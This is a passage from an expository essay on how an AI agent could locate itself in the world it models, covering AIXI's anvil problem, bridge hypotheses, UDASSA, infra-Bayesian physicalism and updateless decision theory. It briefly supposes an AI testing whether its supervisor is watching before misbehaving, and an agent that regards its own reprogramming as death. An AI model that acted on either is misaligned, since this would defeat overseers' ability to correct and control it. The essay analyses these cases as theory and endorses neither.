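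In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues the case in a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia asks what AIXI would expect to see after the impact. Bensinger answers that this depends on its past. If it has only ever seen the laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing it, and if it has noticed grit on its lens, it may expect a clearer view once the camera is out of the way.

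Xia suggests a scanner that reads the machine's own transistors and adds their states to the input, so that AIXI can learn how its hardware works. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings, but its equation would still make it calculate its future actions as if its memory were certain to stay intact. Xia then proposes that a supervisor punish the robot by lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. This might work for gradual dangers that the supervisor foresees. It is much less reliable on a mountain rescue, where the robot has to work near the edge and a single wrong step would destroy it. AIXI may also notice that the punishments come from the supervisor and test what happens when the supervisor is away.

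Some readers thought this criticism of AIXI was too harsh. One said that his own children would have made this kind of mistake if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger replied that the key question is whether AIXI ever stops making it. Another reader imagined AIXI running on several machines that share data from different places. After losing one machine, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or do anything there, and it could learn to protect the rest. This seems right for every machine except the last, whose loss AIXI would never observe.

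AIXI does have a way of representing its own end. Some of its programs stop printing, so its probabilities for all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the history so far is $h$ and the agent takes action $a$, that probability in environment $\nu$ is

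$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a),$$

where $e$ ranges over the possible next inputs. They prove that for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state in which the reward is zero for ever. It has an odd consequence. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative, although subtracting a constant from every reward normally changes nothing about how an agent behaves.

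Martin and colleagues also prove that the longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimated risk of death on its actual course gets to zero, whatever the true risk is. Suppose an agent is undecided between a safe world and one with a 10% risk of death each day. If it survives 30 days, its odds on the dangerous world are $0.9^{30}$ to 1, so the probability it assigns to that world has fallen from 50% to about 4%, whichever world it is in. It may still expect death from actions it has never tried.

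Strictly speaking, AIXI can represent death, so the anvil problem is narrower than it is usually described. AIXI may watch an anvil flatten an identical robot and correctly predict that the other robot will stop moving. Some of its programs simulate the warehouse, read out the memory of AIXI's own camera, and halt when that memory is destroyed. Others simulate the same warehouse but keep printing pictures afterwards. AIXI's definition doesn't identify the programs that halt as the ones that describe its body.

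### A world and a rule

The proposed repair is to build the connection between body and input into every hypothesis. A hypothesis then has two parts, a physical world $w$ with the agent's machine in it and an observer rule $b$, which Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis. Using the same weights as before, the agent's probability for a pair after the inputs $o_1,\ldots,o_t$ is

$$P(w,b\mid o_{1:t})\;\propto\;2^{-\ell(w)-\ell(b)}\,P(o_{1:t}\mid w,b).$$

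If the robot's best rule is "the input is whatever this processor's camera writes to its memory", it can work out what the anvil does to the processor and conclude that the input will end. It can also learn about anvils from what happens to a neighbouring robot, if it applies the same rule to both of them. Bensinger observes that somebody who has never taken a hallucinogen can likewise learn roughly what it would do to them, by studying its effects on other brains and assuming that their own experience depends on their brain in the same way.

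The same observation can often be explained either by the hypothesis's model of the world or by its rule linking that world to the senses. Suppose the camera image goes black at six every evening. Perhaps the warehouse lights go off and the rule stays the same, or perhaps the lights stay on and the rule changes at six because the camera shuts down. Both explanations predict the same images, but a robot that needs to see at seven should bring a lamp if the first is true and repair its camera if the second is. With nothing else to go on, the agent has to compare the complexity of a lighting schedule with that of a camera fault. If complicated rules are penalized too lightly, the agent can pair a world containing one pebble with a rule that stores the whole history of images. If they are penalized too heavily, it will prefer a world that consists of coloured rectangles just like its images.

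In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger himself worries about getting these penalties wrong and about permanently separating physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses. A framework that suits one kind of brain might also fail if the brain's owner extended their visual cortex onto new hardware.

A robot can't learn from observation alone whether its observations will end when an anvil breaks its camera. The rule "read this camera's memory, and if it breaks, there are no more observations" agrees with "read this camera's memory, and if it breaks, read the next robot's" on everything the robot has seen. Watching the next robot doesn't help, because the second rule is compatible with any facts about that robot's body. Only the prior can favour the first rule, presumably because it is shorter. An explicit observer rule lets the agent represent its body, but its expectations about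 losing that body still depend on a judgement of simplicity.

Soares calls the general task naturalized induction, meaning induction by an agent that the world itself computes. He lists three things needed to state this problem as precisely as Solomonoff stated his. The first is the set of worlds that a given algorithm might have to learn. Most programs do not contain that algorithm, and it has proved difficult to define what containing it would mean. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may still surprise us. The second is a way to score the agent, though it is unclear whether the agent should score better for building new sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict. The third is a measure of simplicity for possible realities, which may be harder to define than program length.

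MIRI remarks that this structure certainly isn't how one imagines babies learning. It also notes that each hypothesis still describes a world as if from outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere.

### Weighing places by the length of their address

One proposal, UDASSA (short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), assigns a number to every location. According to the wiki entry *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on an internet mailing list, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. The programmer Hal Finney stated it concisely on the same list in a 2005 post titled *UD + ASSA*.

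The universal distribution is the weighting from Solomonoff induction. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines the measure of any pattern of information as the probability that a fixed universal computer prints it when given a random program. This is roughly $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the pattern. Under the self-selection assumption, you should regard your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with high-measure ones more likely. Observer-moments are stretches of experience too brief to contain any noticeable change.

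A program could store the robot's whole state of mind and print it directly, but it would have to be enormous. Finney expects most of the measure of observers like us to come from programs in two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks the observer out of it. The second part is a kind of address, such as "go to this place at this time and read these memory cells in this order". If $s$ is the program that does the picking, the location's weight is approximately

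$$2^{-\ell(w)-\ell(s)}.$$

The picking program serves as an observer rule, since its output is the agent's experience. Its length also determines how likely the agent is to be at the location the program picks, so UDASSA needs no separate rule such as SIA or SSA.

This softens the presumptuous philosopher's problem. When the simulator ran the robot's program a million times after tails, SIA made the robot practically certain of tails. Under UDASSA, specifying one run out of a million takes about 20 bits, which cuts each run's weight by a factor of about a million. The runs together therefore weigh about as much as a single run would. The weights of all the addresses in a world add up to at most 1, provided that no complete address is the beginning of another, so a world cannot gain unlimited weight by filling up with observers. A new copy still adds to the total if it has a short address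 of its own.

Accepting UDASSA means giving up Elga's indifference principle. If two runs in one world cannot tell their situations apart, UDASSA still gives more weight to the one with the shorter address.

### Ten bits in the warehouse

Suppose the coin has landed tails and the shortest program for the resulting world takes 300 bits. Picking out the warehouse run takes another 80 bits, and picking out one of the simulated runs takes 70. The ratio of their weights is

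$$\frac{2^{-(300+70)}}{2^{-(300+80)}}=2^{10}=1{,}024.$$

Both runs are in the same world, so the 300 bits cancel. The robot should apparently favour the simulated run by 1,024 to 1, although both runs receive the same image.

It is hard to see the ten-bit difference as evidence. Evidence for one location over another would be more likely to appear there, and here the input is identical. The difference might come from something irrelevant. If the world contains one simulator and 1,024 similar warehouses, picking out one warehouse takes exactly ten bits, so the robot would be discounting the warehouse because of 1,023 other buildings in which its program does not run.

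The lengths also depend on the language of description. A language with a short built-in name for this particular warehouse might reduce its address from 80 bits to 60, and the odds would then be 1,024 to 1 the other way. The thickness of the wires can matter too. If every wire in the simulator were two atoms thick instead of one, each wire would have two equally short addresses, and the run would count for about twice as much.

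Finney accepts that the choice of universal computer is arbitrary, but argues that the universal distribution is "dominant", meaning it stays within a constant factor of any rival distribution, including those that other universal computers define. The constant depends on the length of a program that translates one description into the other. He considers this distribution a natural choice, perhaps the only one, when no other information is available. The LessWrong forum's entry on *UDASSA* similarly claims that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and a rival way of sampling observers has a bound that depends only on the rival's complexity.

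For ordinary prediction this is a good reply. If two languages disagree by 100 bits about the relative simplicity of two theories, 100 observations make up the difference, provided one theory predicts each observation with certainty and the other gives it even odds. After that, the choice of language hardly matters. But the two runs in the warehouse example receive the same input, so no observation can distinguish them, and the constant factor remains. A translator between two programming languages is usually much longer than ten bits, so a change of language could easily reverse a factor of 1,024.

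The defence works better for large differences. Someone might claim that the robot's program is also running in a boulder, under a code that matches the jostling of the boulder's atoms to the program's steps. The code would have to spell out almost the entire run, which could take millions of bits, and only a language designed for the purpose would make up for that. UDASSA therefore gives a sensible reason to ignore the boulder, but the ten-bit preference for the simulator looks like an artefact.

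A defender might also question the figures of 70 and 80. If a 60-bit routine could search the world for every run of the robot's program, two more bits would be enough to choose among the three runs. Each run would then have a 62-bit address, and the advantage would disappear. Whether the routine could be that short depends on how hard it is to recognise a computation in a mass of physical detail.

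Dai later turned against the theory on other grounds. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) warned that an AI built on it could never come to believe in a non-computable phenomenon, whatever evidence it saw. He had earlier given the example of a device that solves the halting problem by determining whether any given program ever stops, which no computer can do for all programs. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) conceded that this was a challenge, since the theory gives such a device probability zero and we can hardly be certain that none exists. MIRI defends AIXI against a similar complaint by arguing that it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. That defence applies less easily to UDASSA, because Finney uses the distribution to explain what exists as well as to make predictions. Dai still considered the theory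 a useful stepping stone, but gave it up in favour of a theory about choosing policies.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Another way to put the agent into its hypotheses is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. The most direct version applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions and observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result joint AIXI and note that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

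Wyeth and Hutter prove mixed results about joint AIXI. In a very simple environment, where every observation repeats the preceding action, there is a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's predictions of the next observation never converge to certainty. Rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to 1 removes this failure, and the agent then learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps supplying it with input. However, Martin and colleagues interpret the amount by which the original probabilities fall short of 1 as the probability of death, so the rescaled agent can no longer represent its own end in that way. Both results allow an adversary to choose the actions, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose a sequence that causes the failure.

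*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes a stronger assumption, called a grain of truth, that the true universe, including the agent's own behaviour, is among the agent's hypotheses. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions of its observations and actions converge to the truth, even if the future does not resemble the past. The paper also proves that several such agents sharing a world approach a state in which each agent's policy is very nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including the agent itself.

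The assumption is hard to satisfy, because an agent that models others who are modelling it can fall into an endless regress. The paper avoids this with reflective oracles. These are mathematical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, and they randomise where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. The paper uses them to construct agents that consider every computable universe, favour the simple ones and still have a grain of truth. MIRI points out that such agents need unlimited computing power. The construction does not show how Soares's inductor, which is limited to $t$ steps, could believe in its own existence.

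The paper also proves that a preference for simple universes links what an agent expects of itself with what it expects of others. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description can cover both. The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents' choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When two identical copies play, each can expect the other to match its choice and so has a reason to cooperate.

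Self-prediction answers one of Bensinger's complaints, at least in principle. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that a magnet near its processor changes what it does next, whereas AIXI assumes its future actions will follow from its formula. But the agent still receives its history as a series of actions and observations that somebody has already separated from everything else in the universe.

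### What an observer can learn from its records

The approaches so far take the agent's input as given and try to work out what world lies behind it. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) start from the physics and ask what a physical observer could learn from its input. Their toy world contains classical particles, each with a position and a momentum, that follow deterministic laws. An observer is a set of particles together with a "manifest variable", a function that takes the observer's full physical state and returns the part that counts as its record. For example, an observer's record might consist of its particles' positions but not their momenta. The observer learns about an object through an interaction that makes the observer's record depend on the object's state.

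How much an observer can learn also depends on its "ready state", meaning what is known in advance about the equipment that enters the interaction. In one illustration, the observer's final position reveals where the object was before the interaction and what its momentum is afterwards.

The main results are limits on what an observer can learn about an object, which Gonda and colleagues call epistemic horizons. An observer that has only partial information about its equipment beforehand can learn at most half of the object's variables, even if its record is its complete physical state. This resembles the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, although nothing in the model is quantum. Observers generally face tighter limits on predicting an object's state than on working out what it was. If the measurement must also give the same result when repeated, some limit remains even for an observer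 with full access to its own state.

These theorems hold for a simple kind of mechanics in which every reversible change is linear apart from a constant shift. They also assume that the observer already knows how the interaction works and which states its equipment might have started in. Gonda and colleagues stress that the record alone does not determine what the observer knows about the object. In the terms used here, they supply the observer rule and study what follows from it. An agent that also had to learn the rule from its records would be worse off, and for some questions about its surroundings, no amount of further input would help.

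### Testing whether the model contains the agent

The researcher Adam Shimi offers one fairly concrete answer to Soares's question about what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. Shimi proposes to represent both the agent and its world model as Turing machines and to look for the agent inside the model. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a finite set of internal states and a table of transitions, which specify what it writes, how it moves along its tape and which state comes next. On the strictest version of the test, the world model contains the agent if the agent's states can be matched with states of the model so that every transition of the agent has an identical transition between the matching states. In effect, the model calls the agent as a subroutine. Efficient algorithms can check whether such a match exists.

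The strict test does not suit a world with anvils, because once the model has called the agent, it has to follow the agent's computation to the end without doing anything else. Nothing can happen in the warehouse while the robot's program runs, and nothing can interrupt it. Shimi loosens the test so that a single step of the agent may correspond to a whole path through the model's states. The model can now move boxes between two steps of the robot's program, and some of its paths can end before the program finishes. He expects this version to take little computation to check, like the strict one, though he has no exact algorithm for it.

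Both versions test for the agent's program as written, so a world that ran a differently written program with the same outputs would fail. Shimi considers accepting any equivalent program, but then no algorithm can decide in every case whether a model passes.

Even a perfect version of the test would only separate worlds that contain the agent from worlds that do not. A model of the warehouse after tails passes if it contains any one of the three runs, so the robot cannot learn from a pass which run is receiving its camera image.

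## The view that the agent is wherever its computation runs

On the third view, the robot should think of itself as the program and search its world model for every place where that program runs on its camera image. It does not have to work out which run is receiving the image, and no separate rule ties the agent to a camera or a memory bank. If a world runs the program on a picture of a warehouse, the agent should expect to see a picture of a warehouse there.

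### An agent that its environment computes

In AIXI and most other models of agents, the agent runs on its own computer outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that computer in two stages. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can read and rewrite them, while an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. Then they remove the outside machine and have the environment run the code, so the agent has only as much computing time and memory as the environment provides.

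Actions and observations disappear along the way. An environment that can write anything into the agent's memory can write observations there, and it can read the agent's actions from the same place. What remains is a series of states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, where $\pi_1$ is the program that the designers install and each later $\pi_t$ is whatever the environment has made of it. The value of the series so far is

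$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of the next state, $u$ gives the series a score between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 over all time. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those under a length limit. The limit represents how much code the designers are willing to write, and it applies only at the start.

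Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under fixed rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells. It scores 1 at each step while a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. Small travelling patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial block may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge them. The heart may also drift out of the original square, and soon there may be no boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid. By then, $\pi_t$ only picks out the part of the environment that the score depends on.

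An anvil poses no special difficulty for this model, since it is one more thing that can change $\pi_t$. But the formula compares programs from the outside and starts from a place the designers have already picked. The winning program may or may not be good at working out where it is. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the whole computation makes the agent what it is.

### Beliefs about programs and about physics

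*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives the agent itself a way to search for its location. As Vanessa Kosoy explained to Filan (2022) in episode *14* of a research podcast, the agent knows its own source code, considers a description of the universe that favours nobody's point of view, and looks for the places in it where that code is running. The agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

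Kosoy and Appel want to avoid observer rules because such rules give some absurd hypotheses short descriptions. Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera and every pixel goes black. If a hypothesis already contains a rule for the robot's input, specifying this event takes only a few more bits. The robot must therefore take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever its picture is black. A physicist would dismiss this idea immediately, because a camera is a very complicated object in terms of particles and fields, and a law that made an exception for one would be very long.

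A hypothesis in the theory is a joint belief about the physical state $x$ of the universe, which covers its whole history, and a list $y$ that gives an output for every program under consideration. Programs that never stop get an arbitrary entry, which no physical event could contradict. An agent with limited time doesn't know the true list, but its beliefs about the list and about physics are connected. For example, if a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent may not know the result or the number that will appear on the screen, but still know that they will match.

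These beliefs are looser than ordinary probabilities. Kosoy and Appel build on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent can hold a set of probability distributions without ranking them. The agent judges each plan by the worst expected result that any distribution in the set gives. This helps an agent that is smaller than its world, because the agent can describe some regularities and leave the rest open. Holding a set also lets the agent ask how the world would differ if a program had a different output, which makes little sense if its beliefs already fix the output. Kosoy notes that with a single ordinary distribution, more or less every program would count as running all the time.

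### A lamp that records an output

In this theory, a world runs a program if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform applies this test to a hypothesis. It adds to each pair $(y,x)$ a set $\alpha$ of lists of program outputs that fit the physical facts. If a program's output is the same in every list in $\alpha$, the physical facts determine that output and the program is running. If the output differs between lists, the program is not running, or is running only in part.

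The definition is simplest for a hypothesis that only says which pairs $(y,x)$ are possible. If $S$ is the set of possible pairs, the bridge transform allows

$$(y,\alpha,x)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad y\in\alpha\ \text{ and }\ (y',x)\in S\ \text{ for every } y'\in\alpha.$$

So if we hold the physical state fixed and replace $y$ with any other list in $\alpha$, the hypothesis must still allow the resulting pair.

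Suppose a world has one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and one lamp, which is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. The only possible pairs under this hypothesis are (0, off) and (1, on). When the lamp is on, $\alpha$ cannot contain 0, because (0, on) is not a possible pair. So $\alpha$ contains only 1, and this world runs the program. If the lamp is instead always off, the possible pairs are (0, off) and (1, off), so $\alpha$ can contain both outputs and the program need not be running.

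If the lamp is unreliable, each output gives a probability distribution over the lamp being on or off. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is running is at least one minus the overlap of the two distributions. Suppose the lamp lights up 20% of the time if the output is 0 and 70% of the time if it is 1. The distributions share 0.2 for "on" and 0.3 for "off", so their overlap is 0.5 and the probability that the program is running is at least 0.5.

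| How the lamp behaves | Chance of "on" if the output is 0 | Chance of "on" if the output is 1 | Least probability that the program is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows the opposite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies it unreliably | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies it or shows the opposite, depending on a coin that leaves no trace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row adapts one of their examples about mixing hypotheses. A lamp records the program's output whether it shows that output or the opposite. But if nothing in the world records the toss that decided which kind of lamp this is, the light carries no information about the program. If a slip of paper recorded the toss, the lamp and the slip together would count as running the program.

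This is a broad notion of running a program, because the physical facts must depend on the program's output but nothing has to go through its steps. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which revises the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9. A world doesn't run this calculation only if nobody in it could ever work out the product or arrange 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, so a tiled floor can run a multiplication. Likewise, if an engineer finds a shortcut to the robot's exact output and writes the answer in a notebook, the notebook runs the robot's program. A forecast that leaves several outputs open doesn't run it in full.

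### How the robot finds itself

The agent finds itself by applying the same test to its own program, one input at a time. This requires its own source code, which it can obtain through a standard trick called quining. In Kosoy's example, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines that its program lifts the left hand when given a red room as input, and then that it lifts the right hand when given the same input. If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in each case, it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

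In the warehouse, the program outputs "move" or "check" when it receives the camera image. The output affects where a box ends up or what a cell in the simulator's memory contains. The program therefore runs on this image whether the coin lands heads or tails. The image is not evidence for either heads or tails, and the theory leaves no further question about which of the four runs the robot is. If the warehouse existed only after tails, and nothing else ran the program, the robot could ignore heads, because its output would make no difference there.

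The number of runs has no effect either. Kosoy told Filan that for this kind of agent, the number of copies receiving the same input is not well defined. The theory therefore avoids a question that arises under SIA and SSA, which is whether a simulator that performs every step twice contains extra copies. It does distinguish runs with different inputs. If a world runs the program on both a red room and a green one, the agent should expect to see each.

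Somebody could also run the robot's program on invented memories. If the agent counted such runs as its own, it could never trust its records, and so could never learn from them. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent count a run as its own only if the world also ran the program at every earlier point in the remembered history and the remembered actions are the ones the program outputs. Physical interruptions don't break this history, even if someone switches the robot off for a year, as long as its records are intact when it restarts. Kosoy and Appel describe this definition as tentative.

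Kosoy and Appel also check that the theory agrees with the usual model in ordinary cases. If a world keeps the agent separate from its environment and never simulates it on inputs it doesn't receive, the bridge transform picks out exactly the agent's actual history. A selfish agent then values each policy as it would in the usual model. The two models can disagree if the world does contain such a simulation, because under this theory the agent should expect to experience the simulated inputs too.

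### Why a rock does not run every program

For any rock and any program, one can contrive a code under which the rock's atoms match the program's steps. If an agent is wherever its computation runs, the robot would then seem to be in every rock. Any theory that locates agents by their computations has to address this problem.

UDASSA discounts the rock because the code is so long. The bridge transform instead tests whether the rock would have been different if the program had output "check" rather than "move", without considering the code. The atoms would have moved in the same way, and only the code would have had to change, so the rock does not have to count as running the program.

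This seems to me the right kind of answer, but it depends on the hypothesis that goes into the transform. Someone could propose an elaborate law by which the rock's atoms do depend on the robot's output, and only evidence together with a preference for simple hypotheses can exclude it. Kosoy told Filan that the agent should start with a prior in which any connection between programs and physics is possible, then narrow the possibilities through experience. Her paper with Appel does not define that prior, although she thinks constructing one would not be hard. The theory removes the observer rule, but the agent still has to learn how programs and physics are connected.

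A hypothesis at the other extreme is that the world runs the program on every possible input. Such a world would match anything the robot saw. Kosoy and Appel reply that hypotheses like this typically have little influence on what the agent does, because everything happens in such a world whichever policy the agent picks.

A subtler difficulty comes from what the agent already knows. Suppose that, under the robot's hypothesis, some program is certain to output 1. Every list that the hypothesis allows then gives 1, so the lists in $\alpha$ cannot disagree, and the program counts as running even if the lamp is always off. What a world runs then seems to depend on what somebody knows about mathematics. Kosoy and Appel raise this problem themselves and reply that if an agent in the world has learned the output, its memory is a physical record of it. That is a good reply where the agent is part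 of the world in question. It is less convincing for a hypothesis about a world that contains neither the agent nor any other record of the output, and they leave a formal account to later work.

### Goals over computations

Kosoy and Appel also state the agent's goals in terms of computations. Their loss function $L(y,\alpha)$ depends only on what programs output and on which of them the world runs. An agent that wants paperclips wants the world to run a computation that models a world full of paperclips. A selfish agent wants the world to run its own program on pleasant inputs. Kosoy and Appel don't state goals in terms of physical states because each hypothesis may describe those states differently, perhaps as quantum fields. A goal about paperclips would then need a rule for finding paperclips among the fields, which would bring back the problems of observer rules.

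Such an agent values a simulated paperclip as much as a steel one. It also cannot care how many times the world runs exactly the same computation. The warehouse robot's goal subtracts $c$ for each of two identical simulated runs. $L$ cannot express this by counting runs, so it would have to refer to some other computation, such as one that keeps the accounts.

The original theory has a more serious restriction, which its inventors call the monotonicity principle. With the outputs held fixed, running more programs can never make things worse:

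$$L(y,\alpha)\le L(y,\beta)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \alpha\subseteq\beta.$$

A smaller set leaves fewer outputs open, so more computations are running. Suppose a selfish agent has only two possible experiences, a pleasant red room and an agonising green one. The principle requires it to rank having both at least as high as having the red room alone, and having neither lowest. Death is therefore always its worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. If the agent instead cares about the whole world, no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything. People can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle is a poor model of what they want.

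The principle follows from the definition of the bridge transform. When the lamp is always off, $\alpha$ can contain both outputs, but it can also contain just one of them, which the definition permits whatever the lamp does. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never certain that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel justify this by arguing that a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations, perhaps below the level of quantum fields. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it wants a program not to run, it plans as if the program is already running and nothing it does can help.

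The forum essay *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates where this leads with an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it assumes they already contain countless exact copies of this torture. One more copy would add almost nothing to the total. The agent also assumes that the quarks contain no copies of the ice cream, because such copies would be good news. It therefore chooses to create and torture the person to get the child the ice cream.

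The essay attributes the conclusion to infra-Bayesianism in general, combined with the assumption that exact copies of a bad event add less and less badness. Kosoy replied that the conclusion also requires uncertainty so wide that anything might be running somewhere. Her theory assumes this uncertainty because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a finer description of the world, but she does not know whether the assumption is necessary.

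In the 2021 paper, she and Appel considered several responses to the principle. They thought it most plausible that humans are not agents of this kind. They also suggested that the formalism might be wrong, or that one might accept the consequences. Another possibility was that an agent that seems to prefer death is really betting on an afterlife, since nobody can have learned from experience that death is the end. They argued that an AI with such a loss function might do little harm in practice, because it would rarely have to choose between the end of everything and something worse. That is not much comfort, since one would especially want it to choose correctly in those rare cases.

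### The repair and its price

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version, called the conservative bridge transform, starts from the possibilities allowed by the original in which $\alpha$ is as large as possible. Roughly, a program now runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. A further step ensures that no hypothesis can assign high confidence to a program's output unless the program is running somewhere. If the lamp is always off and the output is unknown, $\alpha$ must now contain both outputs. The agent can be sure that the program isn't running, and it can prefer that the program not run. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy.

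The conservative transform also completes the answer to the rock objection, because it lets the agent rule out that the rock is running the robot's program. Under the original transform, the rock did not have to count as running the program, but the agent could never rule out that it did.

Kosoy and Appel thought of a similar workaround in 2021 but criticised it because it spoils the theory's good behaviour when a hypothesis becomes more precise. They expected this to interfere with learning. The 2025 version still has a problem of this kind and gives a small example, in which the world has only one possible physical state and a program has two possible outputs. If the hypothesis leaves everything open, the conservative transform makes it certain that the program isn't running. If the hypothesis then specifies that the output is the first of the two, the transform implies that the program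 is running. The extra information introduces a possibility that the vaguer hypothesis excluded, even though nothing in this world could vary with the output.

It is unclear how much this matters. The revised theory still lacks proofs that its agents learn, which the 2025 text calls the biggest remaining gap. Without such proofs, the repair shows that an agent that locates itself by its computation can prefer fewer computations to run, but not that it can reliably find out which ones are running.

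### Two versions of one program

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) remark in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that if two robots run the same source code, their decisions are logically connected. It is harder to say what an agent should think about a robot whose code differs slightly from its own.

Suppose engineers rewrite the robot's program to run faster without changing any of its outputs. Shimi's test looked for the program as written, so it would miss the new version. The bridge transform finds it if the agent's hypothesis includes the fact that the two programs' outputs always match. Any physical record of one program's output is then also a record of the other's. In Orseau and Ring's model, by contrast, the environment has access to the code itself. They note that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and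 every other agent a reward of 1.

Suppose the new version gives different outputs for a few images. If the agent knows which images these are, then under the theory the two programs are different agents for those images and the same agent for the rest. Once the new version has acted differently, the old program will not treat the resulting history as its own, because that history contains an action the old program would never have taken.

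If the agent doesn't know which images are affected, it may treat the difference as random. If the new version gives the same output as the old one 90% of the time, a box in the new robot's warehouse moves with probability 0.9 when the old program outputs "move" and 0.1 when it outputs "check". These distributions overlap by 0.2, so by the rule for the unreliable lamp, the old program is running in the new robot with a probability of at least 0.8. An 80% probability is strange here, because the agent can see that the new robot is in full working order.

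The question becomes practical when the engineers install the new version in the robot itself. Orseau and Ring's model treats this as one more change from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$ and uses the designers' scoring function to evaluate it. A selfish agent of Kosoy and Appel's original kind would regard the update as death from the first point at which the new outputs differ from the old ones, even though the robot goes on moving boxes. Learning from experience does not threaten the agent in this way, because experience enters the program as input and leaves the code unchanged. But the programmer chooses where to draw the line between input and code, so the agent would have survived the update if the engineers had stored the same changes in a data file that the program reads.

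## The view that the agent should choose a policy and leave its location open

The views discussed so far try to tell the robot where it is, or at least where its program is running. On the fourth view, it can choose well without knowing. Every run in the warehouse example executes the same program on the same image, so every run gives the same output. The robot therefore has just two policies to compare, "move" on this image and "check" on this image. "Check" is worth 0. "Move" earns 3 if the coin lands heads and $3-2c$ if it lands tails, so its expected value is

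$$\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\,(3-2c)=3-c.$$

The robot should output "move" if $c$ is below 3. This calculation uses the chance of each side of the coin and the payoffs in each world, which nobody disputes, and not the chance of being in the warehouse, which is 1/2 under SIA and 2/3 under SSA. If the robot might receive several different images, it picks the policy with the best expected result overall, and each run then looks up the output for the image it receives.

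### Choosing for every copy at once

Wei Dai gave up UDASSA for a theory of this kind, now called updateless decision theory (UDT), which he set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent has its own source code $S$ and a string $X$ that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string $Y$. It represents the ways the world might be as programs, looks for every place where one of them calls $S$ with input $X$, and works out how the program would continue after each possible output. Then it chooses the output with the best expected result. If a world contains a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output as $S$, the agent counts that subroutine's effects too.

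The agent usually can't run these programs to the end, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a placeholder for some method of forming beliefs about calculations it has not finished. How such a method should work was an open problem.

An ordinary Bayesian who sees $X$ sets the probability of every world without $X$ to zero. Dai's agent leaves those worlds at their original weight. The two usually make the same choices, because the agent's output on $X$ has no effect in a world where $X$ never occurs. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it gets a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy for the whole game is to state the proportion of red among the balls that remain. After one red ball, Dai's agent therefore says 4/9, as a Bayesian would, but without revising any probabilities.

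The first version of the theory had a flaw: the agent chooses an output only for what it observes and has to guess what it would do if it observed something else. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates this with another coin toss. Someone shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but the agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, would choose differently. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it would ask for $10 on seeing the other side, asking for $10 is worth $8 and asking for $20 is worth $4, so it asks for $10.

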